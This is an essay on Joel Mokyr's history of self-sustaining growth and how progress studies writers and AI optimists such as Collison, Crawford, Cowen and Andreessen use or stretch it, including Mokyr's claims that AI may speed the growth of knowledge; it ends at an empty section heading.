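# Joel Mokyr's history of growth and its use by progress studies and AI optimists

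## Mokyr's explanation of why growth became self-sustaining

Joel Mokyr, born in Leiden in 1946, is an economic historian at Northwestern University who studies why technology began to improve and then kept improving. In 2025 he won half of the Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress", according to the citation in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who built mathematical models of growth through innovation, shared the other half. Mokyr developed his argument over several decades and five main books. *The Lever of Riches* (1990) is a history of invention, *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) contains his theory of knowledge, and *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) is about Britain. *A Culture of Growth* (2016) covers the beliefs of European scholars between 1500 and 1700. *Two Paths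 to Prosperity* (2025), written with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, compares Europe and China over a thousand years. Members of the progress studies movement, which Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen named in 2019, study the causes of progress to speed it up. They and many AI optimists draw on Mokyr's work.

Economies grew before the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from 1760 to 1830. Fifteenth-century Europeans learned to print with movable type, cast iron and cross oceans, but that burst of invention petered out, as earlier ones had. So in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr (1999) asked why the Industrial Revolution continued past about 1820, and treated why it happened at all as secondary. The industrial countries went on to grow by almost 2 per cent a year, which Nobel Prize Outreach (2025) points out is enough to double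 incomes within a working life.

Mokyr bases his explanation on a distinction between two sources of growth. Smithian growth, named after Adam Smith, comes from trade, specialisation and secure property. It runs into diminishing returns once markets work well, and bad government can reverse it. Schumpeterian growth, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, comes from new useful knowledge, Mokyr's term for knowledge of nature that can serve production. Mokyr (2017) argued in *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* that Schumpeterian growth can last much longer. The historical question is then why Europeans began to produce useful knowledge steadily.

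### From competing states to skilled mechanics

Europe after 1500 consisted of small and medium-sized states whose rulers competed with one another. A ruler could ban a book or threaten its author, but the author could often move to the next state. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth notes in *Culture and the Great Escape* that the Middle East and India also went through long periods of political division, so division alone was not enough. Mokyr credits the combination of political division and a shared culture. Educated Europeans lived under many rulers but shared Latin, the classics and (mostly) Christianity, so an idea that one government suppressed could still reach readers elsewhere.

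The scholars who corresponded across these borders called their community the Republic of Letters. They competed for reputation because it attracted patrons, who provided an income and time to work. A scholar who kept a discovery secret gained no reputation from it. Open science, the practice of publishing results for others to check, grew out of this self-interest. Nobody planned it, as Spolaore (2019) points out in *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her*, a review of *A Culture of Growth*. In *Two Paths to Prosperity*, Mokyr and his co-authors trace the roots further back, to the medieval Church's ban on marriage between cousins. The ban weakened extended families, and Europeans got used to cooperating with non-relatives in guilds, self-governing cities and universities. In China, clans filled much of the role that these institutions played in Europe.

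The idea that mattered most in this competition was that people could understand nature and use what they learned to live better. Francis Bacon was its leading early advocate, and by 1700 it was common among educated Europeans, as counts of words in printed books also suggest. Mokyr calls its 18th-century form the Industrial Enlightenment, a programme to improve production by studying nature and to link scholars with artisans. This was only a small part of the Enlightenment, and it leaves out most of Hume, Kant and Montesquieu. According to *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr 2024), the programme called on scholars to direct research at practical problems in fields such as navigation, medicine and manufacturing, and to make the results cheap to obtain and easy to find.

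Mokyr is fairly cautious about how much the belief in progress explains. In 2017 he wrote that this belief "may not have been sufficient to bring about economic growth", though it may have helped overcome resistance to it.

The belief also had to reach the workshops. For most of history the people who knew things (*savants*, in the French terms Mokyr uses) had little to do with the people who made things (*fabricants*). In 18th-century Britain they met in coffee houses, masonic lodges and provincial clubs, the best known of which was the Lunar Society of Birmingham. James Watt, who transformed the steam engine, had close friends among Scottish academics, including the chemist Joseph Black. Manufacturers' problems, in turn, gave scientists something to investigate. It is not clear how typical Watt was. Voth cites archival work on the English Midlands suggesting that most local businessmen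 treated science as entertainment and that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton were highly unusual.

Most craftsmen never met a scholar, so much depended on how easily they could find things out. Mokyr uses the term "access cost" for the time, money and effort a person spends to find and use knowledge that someone else already has. A society's access cost is that of whoever can learn the thing most easily. Quantum mechanics is nearly inaccessible to the average person but quite accessible to an advanced physics student, so a society that can find the student has a low access cost. Printing and better postal services lowered access costs in the 18th century, as did deliberate efforts to record craft knowledge. The French academy compiled 80 volumes on the crafts, over 13,000 pages, and Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* put into print skills that artisans had guarded. Mara Squicciarini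 and Nico Voigtländer later found that French places with *Encyclopédie* subscribers adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. This is some of the better evidence for the link, although subscribers may have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

Inventions would have done little good without people who could build, install and repair machines. Much of what a good mechanic knows cannot be written down, and Britain had the advantage in this kind of knowledge. Mokyr sums up the difference as "The English engineered and produced; the French wrote about it". In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), he traces British skill to apprenticeship. On the continent, guilds regulated training heavily until the French Revolution. In England a boy could look for a master who suited him, so masters had to compete, and Mokyr thinks the training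 was far better as a result. By the mid-18th century, continental manufacturers who wanted to run a sophisticated machine looked for an English engineer.

Mokyr uses the skills argument to explain why Britain went first. He thinks other western European countries would have found their own way to growth without the British example. Spolaore finds this surprising, and reasonably so, because Mokyr firmly insists elsewhere that nothing about modern growth was inevitable.

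### The feedback between two kinds of knowledge

The causes described so far could have produced a larger burst of invention that still ended. To explain why invention continued, Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two sets. Propositional knowledge, written Ω, is what people know about nature. It includes science but is much wider, ranging from Newton's laws to the regularities of ocean currents and the properties of timber. Prescriptive knowledge, written λ, is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe, a design or a technique.

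A technique in λ rests on some part of Ω, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. Somebody has to know this base, but the person using the technique need not. Mokyr says he typed his paper on a computer whose physics he barely understood. When the base is narrow, people can use the technique but struggle to improve it, because they cannot tell which of its features matter. In the extreme case, which Mokyr calls a singleton technique, people know only that the technique works.

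His best example is vaccination. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that deliberately infecting someone with cowpox, a mild disease, gave protection against smallpox. The vaccine was an enormous success, but for most of a century it led to no others, because nobody knew why it worked or how to do the same for another disease. Doctors also misused it through ignorance, and smallpox kept flaring up until the end of the 19th century. They lacked the germ theory of disease. Girolamo Fracastoro had proposed a version of it in 1546 but could not prove it. Mokyr calls knowledge "tight" when the evidence is good enough for people to act on it with confidence, so a wider base requires good evidence as well as the right idea. The germ theory became tight only in the last third of the 19th century, and new vaccines came after that.

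Knowledge also moved from technique to science. Louis Pasteur's work on germs began partly with puzzles in fermentation, a very old technique. In the feedback at the centre of the theory, additions to Ω help people improve techniques, and techniques supply new puzzles, better instruments and practical proof that a theory is right. The feedback is positive when growth in either set raises the marginal product of the other, so an extra piece of science yields more when there is more technology to apply it to, and vice versa. Before the 18th century, on Mokyr's account, negative feedback dominated because population growth absorbed the gains or vested interests blocked the new technique.

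Julius Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, turned this into something measurable, with one elasticity for each direction:

β(Ω→λ) = ∂ ln(innovation in λ) / ∂ ln(spillover from Ω to λ)

β(λ→Ω) = ∂ ln(innovation in Ω) / ∂ ln(spillover from λ to Ω)

The loop is positive when both numbers are above zero. The first is above zero if technical works that drew more on propositional knowledge were more innovative than other works in the same field and year. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to compare about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then ran to about 55 words and served as short abstracts. A work counts as innovative if it resembles later works in its field more than earlier ones. The relationship between drawing on propositional knowledge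 and innovation was neutral or negative in the early 17th century and turned positive around 1740, roughly when Mokyr's theory predicts. Spillovers from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry and drama, showed no such pattern.

This is the first quantitative test of the feedback, and it offers some support for Mokyr's explanation. However, the result is a correlation between measures of textual similarity. Koschnick also left out the life sciences, so the test does not cover vaccination. Mokyr advised on the project.

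Mokyr accepts much of the old objection that tinkerers made the Industrial Revolution and scientists had little to do with it. With few exceptions, he wrote, the scientific discoveries of the period found economic uses only after 1830. Before then, engineers took from science the habit of accurate measurement and controlled experiment, and a confidence that nature follows rules. The first theories of waterwheels, for example, were usually wrong, but they gave engineers such as John Smeaton something definite to test, and the engineers' data improved the theory in turn. The improved designs Koschnick describes captured 60 to 80 per cent of the water's energy, compared with around 30 to 40 per cent for traditional wheels.

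### The Romans and spectacles

Mokyr's favourite example of a technique that a society failed to develop is eyeglasses, which the Romans never made. Eyesight deteriorates with age in every society, upper-class Romans could read, and they had glass. Seneca even noticed that a glass of water magnifies what is behind it. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Mokyr explains that the Romans had no science of optics and no interest in one, that their scholars looked down on manual work and did not talk to artisans, and that they had no concept of progress. They built fine aqueducts, but once an engineer had solved a problem, they stopped working on it. Mokyr admits that he has no good answer to why they missed spectacles in particular.

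I would put different weights on these reasons.

 

The Romans' failure to invent spectacles is better explained by the gap between people who knew things and people who made them. Their lack of a concept of progress cannot be the reason, because medieval Europeans invented spectacles well before a belief in progress took hold. Knowing some optics was not enough either, since Mokyr notes that the Chinese under the Song dynasty understood optics but did not make eyeglasses. The lack of a concept of progress does help explain why the Romans tended to stop improving something once it worked.

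### Allen's rival account

The strongest competing explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen, is based on prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal and replaced workers paid for itself in Britain. The same machine would have lost money where labour was cheap and fuel expensive. On this view, Europeans elsewhere may have been just as clever and enlightened, but they had less reason to build the machines.

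Mokyr replies that Allen has misread the wages. British workers earned more because they produced more. They had been better fed as children (British soldiers were on average two inches taller than French ones) and were better trained. If a worker costs twice as much and produces twice as much, labour costs no more per unit of output, and the employer has no special reason to save on it.

Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested the two accounts across English counties. Mechanical skill, but not nearness to coal, predicted where the textile industry grew, and counties with low wages in 1760 tended to have more textile workers later. These results seem to count against Allen, but Voth objects that Allen's argument compares countries, so differences between English counties cannot settle it. The researchers also measured skill indirectly, from the birthplaces of mechanics in the 1851 census.

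Voth and colleagues draw evidence from the Napoleonic Wars, when the navy and army took more than one in ten working-age Englishmen. Threshing machines spread faster both where recruitment had left farmers short of labour, as Allen would predict, and where there were more apprentices in mechanical trades, as Mokyr would predict. Both mechanisms probably operated. Allen's better explains why a particular machine was profitable in a particular place, and Mokyr's better explains why the improvements kept coming.

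Spolaore points out that because modern growth began only once, its cause is extremely difficult to establish. This is a reason to doubt any cultural explanation. Many things set 18th-century Europe apart from other places and times, and nobody can rerun history without the Republic of Letters. Studies like Koschnick's can test whether one link in Mokyr's account worked as he describes, but they cannot show that growth would have failed without it.

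### A test of faithful use

The following sections judge uses of Mokyr's history by this report's own standard, because he did not provide one. A use is faithful if the writer reports his claim correctly, keeps its conditions, and says where the argument goes beyond the history. For example, a writer misreports Mokyr by saying he proved that optimism causes growth, and drops his conditions by saying that more science brings more growth without mentioning access costs and skilled mechanics.

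Under the third condition, people can draw lessons for the future as long as they make the inference explicit and support it with separate evidence. Mokyr does this himself when he writes that growth based on knowledge could continue forever, "though there is no way of really knowing this for sure".

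## How progress studies uses Mokyr's account of belief in progress

Mokyr presented the argument of *A Culture of Growth* to general readers in a November 2016 essay for The Atlantic, *Progress Isn't Natural* (Mokyr, 2016). He describes the belief that people can and should work to make the world better, and dates it to the two centuries between Columbus and Newton. Before then, most people thought that history moved in cycles or that higher powers decided its course. In a lecture, *Economic Progress and its Discontents*, Mokyr (2023) said again that such a belief "does not come naturally to us".

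In the 2016 essay, the main obstacle to belief in progress is respect for the past. Scholars in most societies assumed that earlier sages had already found everything worth knowing, so learning meant reading Aristotle, the Talmud, the Koran or the commentaries on Confucius. Europeans could believe in progress only once they decided that they knew more than the ancients, and after 1500 they found much evidence that they did. Aristotle had taught that the stars never change, but Tycho Brahe saw a supernova in 1572. Aristotle had also written that the tropics were too hot to live in, but European sailors met people who lived there. With telescopes and microscopes, scholars saw things that no ancient writer could have seen. Printing made knowledge much harder to lose, so scholars began to think of it as cumulative.

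Mokyr warns in the essay that belief alone "is not enough", but his next sentence makes growth sound like a decision: "The modern world began when people resolved to do so." A reader could reasonably conclude that people can make that decision again. Less than two weeks later, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz drew a similar lesson. a16z (2016) compared the Republic of Letters to the early blogosphere and presented Mokyr as arguing that the conditions behind the Republic of Letters may be the ones growth needs today.

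### The 2019 article and its critics

Progress studies got its name in July 2019, also in The Atlantic. In *We Need a New Science of Progress*, Collison and Cowen (2019) argue that too few people study what has raised living standards over the past two centuries. They open with William Barton Rogers, who proposed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1861. Rogers and other reformers rebuilt American universities partly on German lines, which Collison and Cowen call "progress engineering". They want researchers to work out how to train talented people, how to fund science and why some organisations do so much better than others. They compare the new field to medicine because its goal is "to treat, not merely to understand".

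Most of their evidence concerns institutions. They cite a study in which long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made scientists 96 per cent more likely to produce breakthrough work, and another in which management training raised productivity at Italian firms by 49 per cent over 15 years. They also point out that in 1980 the US National Institutes of Health gave 12 times as much money to scientists under 40 as to those over 50, but that by 2019 the older group was getting five times as much as the younger.

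Collison and Cowen never name Mokyr in the founding article of progress studies. They mention the Industrial Revolution in one sentence, as a burst of progress in northern England. The antecedents they list are the economics of innovation, a movement for "applied history", and a centre at Arizona State University that encourages optimistic thinking through fiction. They come closest to Mokyr's subject when they say the centre is almost certainly right that imagination and ambition matter. The text gives no evidence that they were applying his history.

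Many academics were indignant. In Project Syndicate, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle reported their complaint that many researchers were already working on these questions, including why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. Gina Neff of Oxford called sociology "Progress Studies 1.0". *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, in the history-of-science magazine Lady Science, mocked the assumption that a society that commits itself to studying progress will get more of it.

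Collison and Cowen had anticipated the complaint about existing scholarship. They concede that there is plenty of it, but say it is fragmented and seldom confronts the practical questions. Cowen quoted this point when he announced the article in *We need a new science of progress* (2019), on his blog Marginal Revolution. Coyle agrees with much of it. She argues that universities promote people for specialised papers, which makes it hard for researchers to work together across disciplines.

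This answer fits Mokyr's work only in part. *A Culture of Growth* combines economics, the history of science and models of cultural evolution, so it is a poor example of fragmented scholarship. But Mokyr wrote it to explain the past, and it offers little direct help to a research funder deciding what to do next year.

### What Collison, Crawford and Cowen took from Mokyr

The evidence of Mokyr's influence is firmer outside the 2019 article. Collison includes Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* in *Growth Collection*, a reading list of about 20 items, and also refers readers to Mokyr in an entry about the rise of an "engineering culture". His note on the book repeats a sentence from its standard blurb, so the list is good evidence that he recommends the book, but not of what he learned from it. Other items on the list are about quite different explanations, such as the finding that ideas are getting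 harder to find.

Collison was much more explicit three years after the article, when Ezra Klein interviewed him for The New York Times' *We Know Shockingly Little About What Makes Humanity Prosper* (2022). He named Mokyr and the historian Anton Howes among scholars who conclude that an "improving mind-set" spread before and during the Industrial Revolution, and said he thought they were right. In his view, comparisons between England, Scotland and Ireland rule out most alternative explanations, such as coal, patent law and population pressure. He called these his best guesses and said the mind-set might not have been sufficient.

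This is a fairly careful use of Mokyr, and it keeps the qualification that belief may not be enough. But Collison says the mind-set became "pervasive", while Mokyr's believers were a small educated minority. Collison also uses the mind-set to explain why England was ahead of its neighbours, whereas Mokyr treats belief in progress as shared by educated people across much of Europe and explains Britain's lead by its skilled mechanics.

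Mokyr's influence is clearest on Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress to write about the history of technology. In the project's bibliography, Crawford calls *A Culture of Growth* "pivotal in the launch of this project" and credits *The Gifts of Athena* with taking his understanding of science and technology "to a new level". His entry on Robert Allen, who offers the main rival account, explains that Mokyr emphasises the supply of innovation, through scientific knowledge and educated craftsmen, while Allen emphasises the demand for it.

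Crawford is best known for arguing that the world needs a new philosophy of progress. In *Why do we need a new philosophy of progress*, he explains why he does not simply want the old one back. He thinks the enthusiasm that lasted until 1914 was naive and fell apart because it had no answer to the challenges of the 20th century. He offers this as a working hypothesis that needs much more research. He later expanded the argument in The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*.

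Crawford's argument depends on an idea central to Mokyr's book, that belief in progress has a history. If particular people came to hold it at a particular time, later people can lose it. Crawford also describes the old worldview in terms Francis Bacon would have recognised, as the view that nature is imperfect and human reason can improve it. The rest of the argument is Crawford's own, because *A Culture of Growth* stops at 1700 and so cannot explain why the belief weakened after 1914 or show whether growth suffered as a result. Crawford says openly that this part is a hypothesis, as he must to use Mokyr's work faithfully.

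Cowen's link to Mokyr is harder to judge. He interviewed Mokyr on 20 February 2026, released the conversation in July, and called himself "a big fan" of *Two Paths to Prosperity*. But he asked about history, including why the Church changed its marriage rules, why Chinese cities stayed larger than London for so long, how India fits the theory, and what explains the rise of German science. He did not ask how to speed up growth now. AI never came up, so the conversation can't be cited for Mokyr's view of it.

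Cowen and Mokyr came closest to the concerns of progress studies when they discussed Rome in their Conversations with Tyler interview. Cowen suggested that Roman engineering implied some notion of progress, and Mokyr replied that the engineers' efforts to improve things were "not really a social movement". On this view, scattered ambitious individuals are not enough; people have to share a belief in progress and encourage it in one another.

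### Two studies of old books

Mokyr supports his claims about belief mainly with the writings of particular scholars, so a sceptic could suspect that he chose those who fit his argument. Two groups of researchers have used computers to analyse far more books than any historian could read.

Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun, Austin Kennedy and Jared Rubin analysed 173,031 volumes printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They used software to sort the volumes by vocabulary into religion, science and political economy, and measured how much of the language concerned progress. The language of science began to separate from that of religion in the 17th century, and scientific works used more language about progress during the Enlightenment. This language was strongest in books about industry, especially those that combined science with political economy. *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth*, a summary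 on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, presents the paper as useful evidence for Mokyr's hypotheses.

The pattern fits Mokyr's account well, because he thinks belief in progress mattered most where it reached practical people. But the study is evidence about timing rather than cause. It measured what people wrote, and writers on industry may have used the language of progress because they could see machines improving around them. Industrial works were already more progress-oriented in the 17th century, well before the Industrial Revolution, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Even so, a common cause, such as growing trade, could have encouraged both optimism and invention.

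The other study looks at the opposite attitude, resistance to innovation. In 1548 the government of Edward VI threatened to imprison anyone who "doeth innovate" in church ceremonies, and "innovator" remained an accusation for more than two centuries. In *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment*, Stefanski (2026) analyses more than 23,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Stefanski used an AI model to classify long passages from each book by whether they endorsed or rejected four values: deference to authority, discomfort with uncertainty, individualism and patience. A book's score on each value is the share of passages in favour minus the share against. Stefanski combined these scores into an index of resistance to innovation, which rises with the first two values and falls with the other two.

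The index fell by about half between 1000 and 1920. Stefanski also found a decline from 1500 to 1890 in roughly 5,000 books from other collections. To check the AI's judgement, he asked 14 scholars at the University of St Andrews to compare pairs of books, and they agreed with it 93 per cent of the time. Agreement was more likely because Stefanski chose pairs with strong contrasts and set aside cases where a scholar did not know both books or thought them about equal. The check shows that the AI can tell very different books apart, but the history depends on much smaller shifts between generations.

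Stefanski also compared countries, which gives some evidence about effects. Countries where resistance fell earlier or further usually produced more notable scientists and inventors. This is more evidence than Almelhem and colleagues offer, but it is still a correlation, and better schools or greater wealth could have caused both the fall in resistance and the larger number of scientists and inventors. The index is also an indirect measure, since it counts a book that praises obedience as resistant to innovation even if its author had no view about inventors. Project Gutenberg holds the books that later readers thought worth keeping, so it may overrepresent authors whose ideas became accepted.

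If Stefanski is even roughly right about the long decline, European attitudes changed over many generations, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to change a culture quickly. Most of the lasting decline came after 1500, as Mokyr would expect, but the index also fell sharply between about 1130 and 1230, centuries before Bacon or the printing press. Stefanski cautions that the early evidence is thin and that part of this earlier fall later reversed.

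### Whether people can create a culture of progress on purpose

Even if belief in progress helped cause modern growth, reviving it would not necessarily speed up growth today, because the effect depends on what the belief changed. In Mokyr's essay, it freed scholars from deference to ancient texts. Physicists no longer defer to Aristotle, so optimism would have to work in some other way, perhaps by drawing talented people into research or by making voters more willing to pay for it. Those effects may well be real, but showing that they are would require present-day evidence.

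The 20th century also makes it harder to argue for reviving belief in progress. Crawford dates the start of the old belief's collapse to 1914, and in his bibliography he quotes Stanford lectures from 1935 that already called the doctrine of progress "discredited". Yet growth continued. Coyle mentions the mid-century era of mass production as a time of high employment and increasingly broad prosperity, and Robert Gordon, whose book is on Collison's list, dates the great wave of life-changing innovations from 1870 to 1970. Perhaps engineers and the public kept believing in progress after intellectuals stopped, as the buttons from the 1939 fair suggest. Or perhaps the damage from losing that belief takes half a century to appear, but that would make the theory very hard to test.

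It also matters whose beliefs people try to change. In a conversation excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2022), Mokyr told the economist Allison Schrager that growth "is not driven by the masses" and credited a small minority at the top of the distribution. His view gives little support to a campaign to cheer up the general public, and more to efforts aimed at scientists and engineers. Collison's own projects are aimed at scientists. He helped create Fast Grants, which gives scientists money quickly and with little paperwork, and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. When Klein asked what matters most in science, Collison chose the research culture that people pass on in person. His example was the laboratory that Gerty and Carl Cori ran in Missouri, where six future Nobel laureates trained. This answer is closer to Mokyr's account of masters and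 apprentices than to his account of belief.

Mokyr gives a more general reason for doubt in his conversation with Cowen. The medieval Church banned cousin marriage because it was obsessed with incest, wanted to weaken rival organisations and stood to inherit from people who died without heirs. It did not foresee the guilds and universities that followed. Mokyr regards such unintended consequences as "what history is all about". Nobody designed Europe's competing states either, so anyone who wanted to recreate the conditions for growth would be trying to plan what had previously come about by accident.

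People can sometimes deliberately copy what others arrived at by accident, though. Mokyr says that intellectual property was alien to Chinese thinking until 30 or 40 years ago, and that Chinese patents have since "skyrocketed". Self-government has not taken hold in Chinese universities in the same way, because politicians still run them. So a country can import some parts of a culture of growth much more easily than others.

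Bacon is the obvious precedent for progress studies, because he too wanted to change how people pursued knowledge so that they would live better. His admirers founded societies for the purpose, and much of what he asked for eventually happened, but slowly. He died in 1626, more than a century before the link Koschnick measured between science and invention turned positive. Europe's political divisions, which Bacon did not arrange, also helped by protecting the people who carried on his programme.

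Germany is a better precedent. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, its government reformed the civil service and invested heavily in universities, and technical colleges followed. According to Mokyr, Germany's rulers had convinced themselves that becoming a great power required an economy based on science. By 1900 Germany led the world in chemicals and electricity. Mokyr cites work by his former student Ralf Meisenzahl, who found more advanced manufacturing near universities in the mid-19th century, although the universities may have been in places that were already doing well.

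These were the universities that Rogers and the other American reformers copied, so Mokyr's history supports the example Collison and Cowen began with, even though they did not cite him for it. It supports the part of their programme on training and research institutions better than it supports a revival of optimism. The Germans already believed in progress when they started, and they spent their money on laboratories and teachers. They could also look to Britain to see what an industrial economy was like, while a country that already leads the world in technology has no such model.

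## The argument that AI will speed up the growth of knowledge

A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy, so its growth depends on whether people can keep inventing useful things. Mokyr has argued about this for more than a decade with Robert Gordon, his colleague at Northwestern, who thinks people have already made the most valuable inventions. Mokyr first made his reply before today's AI systems existed, and since winning the Nobel prize he has applied it to them.

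### The dispute with Robert Gordon

Gordon bases his argument on what people invented in the past, especially between 1870 and 1970. Nobody can invent indoor plumbing, the telephone or the electrical grid a second time. In Advisor Perspectives' *Two Top Experts Debate the Outlook for Growth*, Gordon suggests that the rapid growth since the 18th century may prove to be "a unique episode". He also expects headwinds such as public debt and an ageing population. In *Is Technological Progress a Thing of the Past?*, Mokyr (2015) summarised the forecast as saying that innovation will be too weak to offset the headwinds and growth will slow to a trickle.

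Mokyr had already answered this "low-hanging fruit" argument in a 2013 essay for VoxEU, an economics website. His better-known answer is that science builds taller ladders, so people can reach branches that were once too high. He also argued that inventions create new problems, which take further inventions to solve.

Mokyr's point that inventions create new problems supports his case less than his point about ladders. In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), he lists leaded petrol, asbestos and the CFCs in spray cans among inventions that did unexpected damage. Replacing CFCs takes innovation, but much of that work restores what people already had. An economy could produce many such inventions and still grow as slowly as Gordon predicts.

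The economist John Kay watched Gordon and Mokyr debate at Columbia University and was persuaded by both. That is reasonable, because they are partly answering different questions. Gordon claims, as Cowen summarises it in a co-written paper, that the inventions of the industrial era brought unique benefits that later ones will not match. Mokyr claims that useful knowledge will keep growing. Both are right if future inventions are plentiful but matter less to daily life than running water did. Mokyr does say that the best inventions may be still to come, though this is more a hope than a finding.

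The founders of progress studies at first held views closer to Gordon's. Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) popularized the low-hanging-fruit argument, and Collison and Michael Nielsen later wrote that science was producing less for the money spent on it.

### Diminishing returns in the Nobel lecture

Mokyr gave his fullest answer in his Nobel lecture on 8 December 2025, which the American Economic Review published in July 2026. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2025) begins with "the curse of concavity", his term for diminishing returns. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, and the gains from trade shrink as trading costs approach zero. Better institutions produce what Mokyr calls Northian growth, after the economist Douglass North, but a country that already has good institutions gains less from improving them further.

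Mokyr argues that technology escapes the curse only if our understanding of nature improves. Otherwise, he writes in the printed text, which Conversable Economist excerpts, "eventually the picking will become leaner and leaner". He therefore agrees with Gordon that gains will shrink in an economy that only refines its existing techniques, but they disagree about how much new science can offer.

Mokyr bases his optimism on the history of instruments. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens without the blur and false colours of earlier ones, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. This helps explain how the germ theory eventually became widely and confidently accepted. X-ray crystallography has led to more than 20 Nobel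 prizes and helped reveal the structure of DNA. In 2015, physicists used lasers to confirm that gravitational waves exist.

Mokyr's lecture includes some evidence that favours Gordon. Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) describes the rising cost of developing a drug, which has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950, after inflation, according to CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's summary of a speech Mokyr gave in Shanghai in March 2026. Drug companies' instruments improved greatly over that period, so better instruments do not guarantee cheaper invention. Productivity growth in rich countries has also slowed since the 2000s, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) reports, even though scientists gained gene editing and much faster computers.

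Mokyr's explanation is that GDP misses much of the gain. He told Aventine that statisticians designed it for an economy of wheat and steel, and that it leaves out most of what people get from GPS or WhatsApp. He admits this view is controversial. According to Knowledge Problem's *Joel Mokyr on Growth, Stagnation, and Technological Progress*, he has also argued that technological change comes in bursts, so a slow decade need not mean it has ended. Either argument may be right, but together they mean that few growth figures could count as evidence against his view.

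Mokyr sometimes leaves out this condition in conversation. In a 10 November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn’t*, he called technological progress "the one thing that doesn't run into diminishing returns". The printed lecture is a better guide to his view because it explains what keeps the returns from falling.

### How the argument extends to AI

On the same podcast, the co-host Bethany McLean asked whether Mokyr would still be optimistic if AI were mainly a "regurgitator" of what people already know. Mokyr replied that a lot of innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can only recombine ideas they know about. If AI makes knowledge easier to find, people will find more ideas to combine. A year earlier, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had similarly written that technologies that make knowledge easier for practitioners to find may strengthen the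 feedback between science and technique.

This part of the argument is strongest for work that crosses fields. A physicist could already look up physics easily but is a beginner in biology. The physicist can now describe a problem to an AI in ordinary words and find out whether biologists have solved it. According to Conversable Economist, Mokyr accepts that individuals may find it harder to master a growing body of knowledge. AI could help with this too, although that is an inference from his argument.

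Mokyr also sees AI as "another tool for us to do research", as he put it in Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025). In *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he compared it to the telescope. Artisans built the first telescopes, and Galileo used one to discover moons around Jupiter. Mokyr expects AI to advance physics, chemistry, biology and economics in the same way. His examples in the lecture include reading medical scans, designing batteries, and GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

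The comparison with telescopes is imperfect because a telescope collects new observations, whereas AI mostly works on data that people have collected by other means. AI can shorten the time between data and theory, but scientists may still have to wait for experiments. Mokyr's other description of AI in the lecture, as "a fabulous RA" (research assistant), fits this role better.

Finally, faster science should lead to better techniques, which should speed up science again. The Nobel committee writes in its paper for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that AI "could grease the positive feedback loop between science and applied technology" if regulation and society are favourable. Mokyr would accept this condition, since he worries more about institutions than about AI itself.

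The committee's booklet for general readers, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler, goes further and says that "Mokyr's work shows that AI could reinforce the feedback". His historical work explains why a tool that lowered access costs and widened the epistemic base would matter, but it can't show whether AI is such a tool, which is a question for present-day evidence.

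### Optimists who name Mokyr

The best-known AI optimist to name Mokyr is Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z. His Techno-Optimist Manifesto (2023) closes with a list of 56 "patron saints", including Mokyr, Ada Lovelace, Friedrich Nietzsche and the fictional John Galt. Andreessen offers the list in place of citations and tells readers that these people's work will make them techno-optimists too. He does not say what he took from Mokyr, and Mokyr's presence on the list is no reason to think he agrees with the manifesto about AI. People at a16z knew his work, since the firm had interviewed him on its podcast in 2016, but that interview was about the Industrial Revolution.

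Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host, told Mokyr on Chicago Booth Review's podcast that Mokyr's optimism in disagreeing with Gordon around 2013 had turned out to be right. AI's progress since then counts against the idea that people had run out of big inventions. But Gordon's forecast was about economic growth, and Zingales gave no growth figures.

Other writers claim less. In Advisor Perspectives' *Five Economic Lessons From a Nobel Winner This Year* (2025), a columnist who knows Mokyr personally recommends his work to readers wondering about the effects of AI. The Conversable Economist blogger, discussing the lecture, adds their own suggestion that AI tools may matter more as a source of new ideas than in the workplace.

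Some of the praise for AI attributed to Mokyr is not his. One of his slides has a paragraph calling AI "the best research assistant ever devised", which he labels as written by ChatGPT in less than 20 seconds. In its summary of the Shanghai speech, CEIBS credits Mokyr with the insight that AI platforms synthesise complex data and provide "real-time recommendations", but this is nearly word for word what ChatGPT wrote. The school also says that AI could unleash more breakthroughs than any previous era, a much bolder claim than Mokyr makes in his interviews.

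### Answers without explanations

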